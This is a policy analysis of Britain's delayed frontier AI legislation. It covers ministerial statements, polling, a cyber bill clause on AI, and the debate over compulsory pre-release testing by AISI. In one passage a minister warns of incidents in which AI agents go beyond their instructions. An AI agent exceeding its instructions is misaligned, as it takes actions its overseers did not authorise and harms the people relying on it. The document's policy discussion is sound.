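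Ministers were keeping to the timetable for copyright set by the data act. Kendall laid a progress report before Parliament on 15 December and had promised the full version by 18 March (Kendall, 2025). Three of her four working groups had met by the time she appeared before the committee. The safety proposals had no date, in statute or otherwise.

### What ministers offered instead

Narayan told the debate that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use". Labour had inherited this approach, which relied on existing laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety. He added that the government would set up a fund to support the assurance market and an "AI growth lab", where companies could try out products under temporarily modified rules.

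Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, had made the best case for this approach earlier in the debate. He said that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating a wheel instead of a car, and that most of the harms MPs had described were old ones that AI made quicker and easier. This argument works well for fraud or faked pictures, but it is less convincing for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because a regulator who waits for the point of use may act too late. Labour had originally treated frontier models as the exception for roughly that reason. Narayan's phrase "vast majority" still left room for exceptions, though he did not say what they were.

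Even familiar harms may be hard to police under existing law. Narayan said equality law prevented AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs and credit. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and doubted that the current framework would produce any.

Chatbots were the most likely subject of a new law. The Online Safety Act requires online services to act against illegal content and material harmful to children, but Kendall told the committee that officials had found it did not cover all chatbots. She said she would ask the regulator, Ofcom, to explain what it expected of the chatbots the Act did cover, and would legislate to close the gaps if necessary. The government was also creating an offence aimed at AI models optimised for child sexual abuse.

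Some of these rules bind frontier developers. A company that builds a model and also runs a chatbot must obey data protection law, and may have duties under the Online Safety Act. A new chatbot law would probably add to those duties. But they cover personal data, illegal content and children. None of the measures Kendall and Narayan described would require a company to let AISI test a model, or to hold back a dangerous one.

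That left AISI, which Narayan said had tested more than thirty frontier models and helped companies strengthen their safeguards against cyber-attacks and biological weapons. This work is useful, and the companies' frequent cooperation suggests they benefited from it. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, objected that AISI's work still depended on the companies' goodwill. Narayan did not repeat Kyle's promise to put AISI on a statutory footing.

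### The critics and the polling

Critics of the delay often cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Of the 3,513 UK residents surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* dates the fieldwork to November 2024 and says the survey used a probability-based panel, which is made up of people selected at random rather than volunteers.

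The survey's sample was good, but the result supports a narrower claim than some politicians made. The peer who called for a bill in November said people would be more comfortable if AI were "specifically regulated", which goes beyond the survey's phrase, "laws and regulation". A minister could accept the figure and answer that Britain already regulated AI. The figure also doesn't show how much voters care about the subject compared with others.

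A later Ada Lovelace poll, published in the week of Kendall's evidence, was more relevant to the dispute. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Such a regulator would have clearer powers than the independent AISI planned in the short bill. The poll is good evidence that the public did not want to rely on companies' promises, but it does not show that people preferred Labour's original plan.

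In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025) of the Ada Lovelace Institute set this polling against the manifesto and argued that the public would trust AI, and organisations could put it to use, only if it was "safe before sale". In the Westminster Hall debate, Onwurah compared AI with the internet, which governments had left largely alone to encourage innovation. She said a few large companies had taken over the internet, and that it lacked the variety and safety people might want. Spencer's party opposed anything like the EU's AI Act, but he thought Labour's failure to say what it planned was itself deterring investment.

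Kendall accepted that public trust mattered, because she wanted people and businesses to adopt AI widely. When the committee asked about assurance, she said there were "much bigger things we need to do to get trust in AI", and that this came back to protecting children online. She may be right about what worries most people, but protecting children online does not address the concern about dangerous models, which may cause harm even if most people never use them.

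In the Lords in November, a peer claimed that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI companies and could cost a business up to €500,000 a year. The minister called this "an extremely good point". Even if the figures are sound, they concern a broad law that covers many kinds of business, so they count against a badly drafted comprehensive bill much more than against a short one aimed at a handful of very large companies.

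After Kendall gave evidence, the government said in a written answer that it would "not hesitate to act where evidence suggests that further action is necessary" (Parallel Parliament). It did not say what evidence would be enough. The Conservatives' February 2024 paper, which Labour had criticised as too slow, had at least listed the conditions under which ministers would legislate.

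## Compulsory testing reconsidered in 2026

Liz Kendall began 2026 with much the same priorities as she had given MPs in December. On 3 March she told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that growth came first. She also wanted every part of the country to benefit from technology, children to be safe online and public services to work better. The day before, she had launched a consultation on children's online safety, which she believed was the most ambitious in the world. She did not list the long-promised consultation on frontier AI among her plans.

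On 13 May the King opened the first new session of Parliament since July 2024, and the government's programme again had no AI bill. Kyle had said he would introduce the comprehensive bill in this session. After twenty-two months in office, ministers could no longer give being new to government as a reason for the delay.

On 8 July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kendall for her main achievements. She named support for British AI companies, including a £500 million fund and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, a ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in science and technology. She did not mention the unfinished bill, but this proves little, because ministers use such questions to advertise what they have done. The ban, however, shows that the government was willing to impose a strict rule on large, mostly American companies. But Britain can manage without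 social media for children, and Kendall told the same committee that AI was now an engine of "hard power". A government that believes this has more to fear from a quarrel with its AI suppliers than from one over children's social media.

### The testing plan that lapsed

In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Keir Starmer's ministers had begun work on compulsory pre-release testing, and that the work lapsed in his last months as prime minister. If so, ministers had gone back to considering the main duty of the short bill without announcing it. The work did not lead to a bill, so it is hard to say which companies the requirement would have covered or whether anyone could have stopped a release.

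A departing prime minister has less authority to settle disputes between departments, so a contested policy can lapse without anyone deciding against it. That would explain the lapse even if Washington and the companies applied no pressure, but not why the next government failed to resume the work.

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers in the next government were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Kyle had proposed no such power for the short bill. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

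### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer that summer, and his government abolished DSIT. Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister but moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. An AI Taskforce now reported directly to the prime minister. Its chair was Patrick Vallance, who had told MPs in February 2025 that there was "no Bill at the moment".

These changes brought AI policy closer to the prime minister, which might have helped a bill that had lacked urgency, but they also removed the secretary of state who would have been responsible for introducing it.

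*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) set out the new government's plans on 12 October. Narayan told Parliament that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were increasingly able to act on their own, and that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which they went beyond their instructions. He wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to manage the risks. Kyle had made almost the same argument for a law in 2024, but Narayan proposed different measures. The government would plan its response to incidents involving agents, look at ways to verify companies' claims about their systems, and consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He praised AISI's independent testing but did not offer to make it compulsory or to give the institute a statutory footing.

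He used stronger language in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told the companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The companies had made roughly that promise at Seoul, and Narayan was now asking them to keep it, whereas Kyle had planned a law.

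Narayan wrote in his statement that the government had spent recent weeks working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. He confirmed that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers would hardly have spent weeks on this, in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, if they had thought the voluntary system made that access secure. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so a law cannot have put the access at risk.

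### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, announced in July 2024, had still not become law at the start of December 2026. It would mainly require organisations that other people depend on to protect their computer systems and report attacks. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a company covered by the bill would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and then warn the customers likely to have been harmed. The bill would cover data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, among others.

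On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would set out the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry. Ministers make secondary legislation under an existing Act, and Parliament can reject it but usually cannot amend it.

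Smith, who opposes the clause, describes it much more dramatically. On her reading, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and order developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that did not comply. These powers would reach foreign developers through the bill's rules on critical suppliers, the companies whose products an essential service relies on. If an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could fall within the bill's scope. So could the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, even if that developer had never dealt with the energy company.

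Both descriptions may be accurate, because a minister can ask for a wide power and intend to use it narrowly. Secondary legislation would determine how much the power affected companies. But Kyle had refused to put such open-ended powers into the data bill, and Smith shares his concern for Parliament's role. The government tabled the clause at the last stage where peers could make substantial amendments, and she expected it to get a single day of real scrutiny.

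If Smith has read it correctly, the clause would keep a small part of the 2024 pledge. It would be binding, it could apply to the companies Labour had in mind, and it could lead to compulsory tests of their models, which no earlier government proposal had put before Parliament as a clause. But it would cover a developer only if an essential service, such as a hospital or power company, used its model, and that will often happen only after release. It probably wouldn't cover the danger that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, since that need not involve an attack on anyone's computers. In effect, the clause extends regulation at the point of use up the supply chain to the developer.

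The bill's final text was still unsettled at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the wording before a bill can become law.

### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

Jonathan Reynolds, Burnham's business secretary, ruled out a testing law on 6 December. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He warned that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He thought no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

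*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He also defended Britain's reliance on sector regulators, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Reynolds made a more specific argument than ministers had offered before, naming a cost and who would bear it. In 2025 they had talked about refining proposals and not rushing.

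Losing access to the newest models would harm Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no large independent developer of general-purpose models. The government now uses frontier AI to defend its own systems. Narayan said that two pilot programmes had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Without the newest models, public services would be worse protected than before, because attackers would still have them.

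Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She uses the figures to argue that regulation already reduces Britain's access to models. They give Reynolds only modest support. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must account for its 7%. The EU has a law that places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but even if it caused the whole difference between the EU and Britain, it affected only about four releases in a hundred, and some of those were just delayed. A stronger argument for Reynolds is that Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company would give it up more easily.

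Officials had a narrower worry, according to Constantin, citing the Guardian. They feared that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Companies might show AISI less if its findings could lead to a fine, even if another body imposed it. That loss would matter because ministers rely on these tests to learn what upcoming systems can do. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

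### Conditions of sale

Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and Chi Onwurah sided with him. Britain can decide what a Californian company may sell to British customers, as it does with foreign cars and medicines, even though it cannot tell the company what to build. Reynolds's remark that no one country could pass such a law is therefore wrong if he meant that Parliament lacks the power. He may instead have meant that the companies might prefer not to sell in Britain, in which case the dispute is about how much the British market is worth to them and how much testing would cost.

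Reynolds was answering calls for a law that nobody in government had drafted, and his objection is much stronger against some versions than others. The burden would be light if the law required only the testing that companies already allow, and much heavier if it added a long approval process with no deadline.

Making testing a condition of sale would protect British customers from a faulty product, but it would do less to prevent catastrophic misuse, which had been the main reason for regulating frontier models separately. Cars and medicines that fail British tests can be kept off the British market, but a dangerous AI model could harm Britain without being sold there. If a company released one in the United States while AISI was still testing it, criminals there could use it against British hospitals the same day. Preventing this would require testing before release anywhere, which Britain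 could secure only if companies were willing to delay a worldwide launch for its sake.

Anthropic reportedly released a model in 2026 without AISI having tested it first. Supporters of a law see this as the failure of the voluntary system that they had predicted. It also lends some support to Reynolds, because it suggests that a leading company can do without AISI's opinion when it wants to. The reason AISI did not test the model matters more, because it determines what a legal duty would have changed. If the company did not want to wait, a duty would have given it a reason to. If the US government obstructed the testing, a British duty would have forced the company to defy Washington or stay out of Britain. Narayan's account of negotiating with the US government as well as the companies makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

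OpenAI has supported binding rules in Britain, which is awkward for Reynolds. A company that asks for regulation is unlikely to leave over it. But a company can support rules in general and still fight those that would delay its products, and OpenAI does not speak for its competitors or the White House. Even so, its support makes it harder to claim that the whole industry would leave. Ministers could have tested that claim by publishing a draft duty and asking each company whether it would comply.

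### Principles abroad

Burnham told MPs in the week before Reynolds's interview that AI had reached a tipping point, and he called for international principles to govern it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that testing before release should become the norm. On 4 December King Charles hosted a summit that produced the Dumfries House Principles.

Calling for international rules while refusing to pass national ones can be consistent. If the government fears that companies will avoid a country that regulates alone, the answer is for several countries to regulate together, and Vallance had said much the same in February 2025. Britain also has a good record as a host, as the Bletchley summit showed.

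Britain already had the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, which Labour had judged insufficient without a law. Another international agreement would create no duties for companies in Britain until Parliament passed an Act. Burnham would also be asking other governments, especially the American one, to restrain companies that his own business secretary was afraid to regulate.
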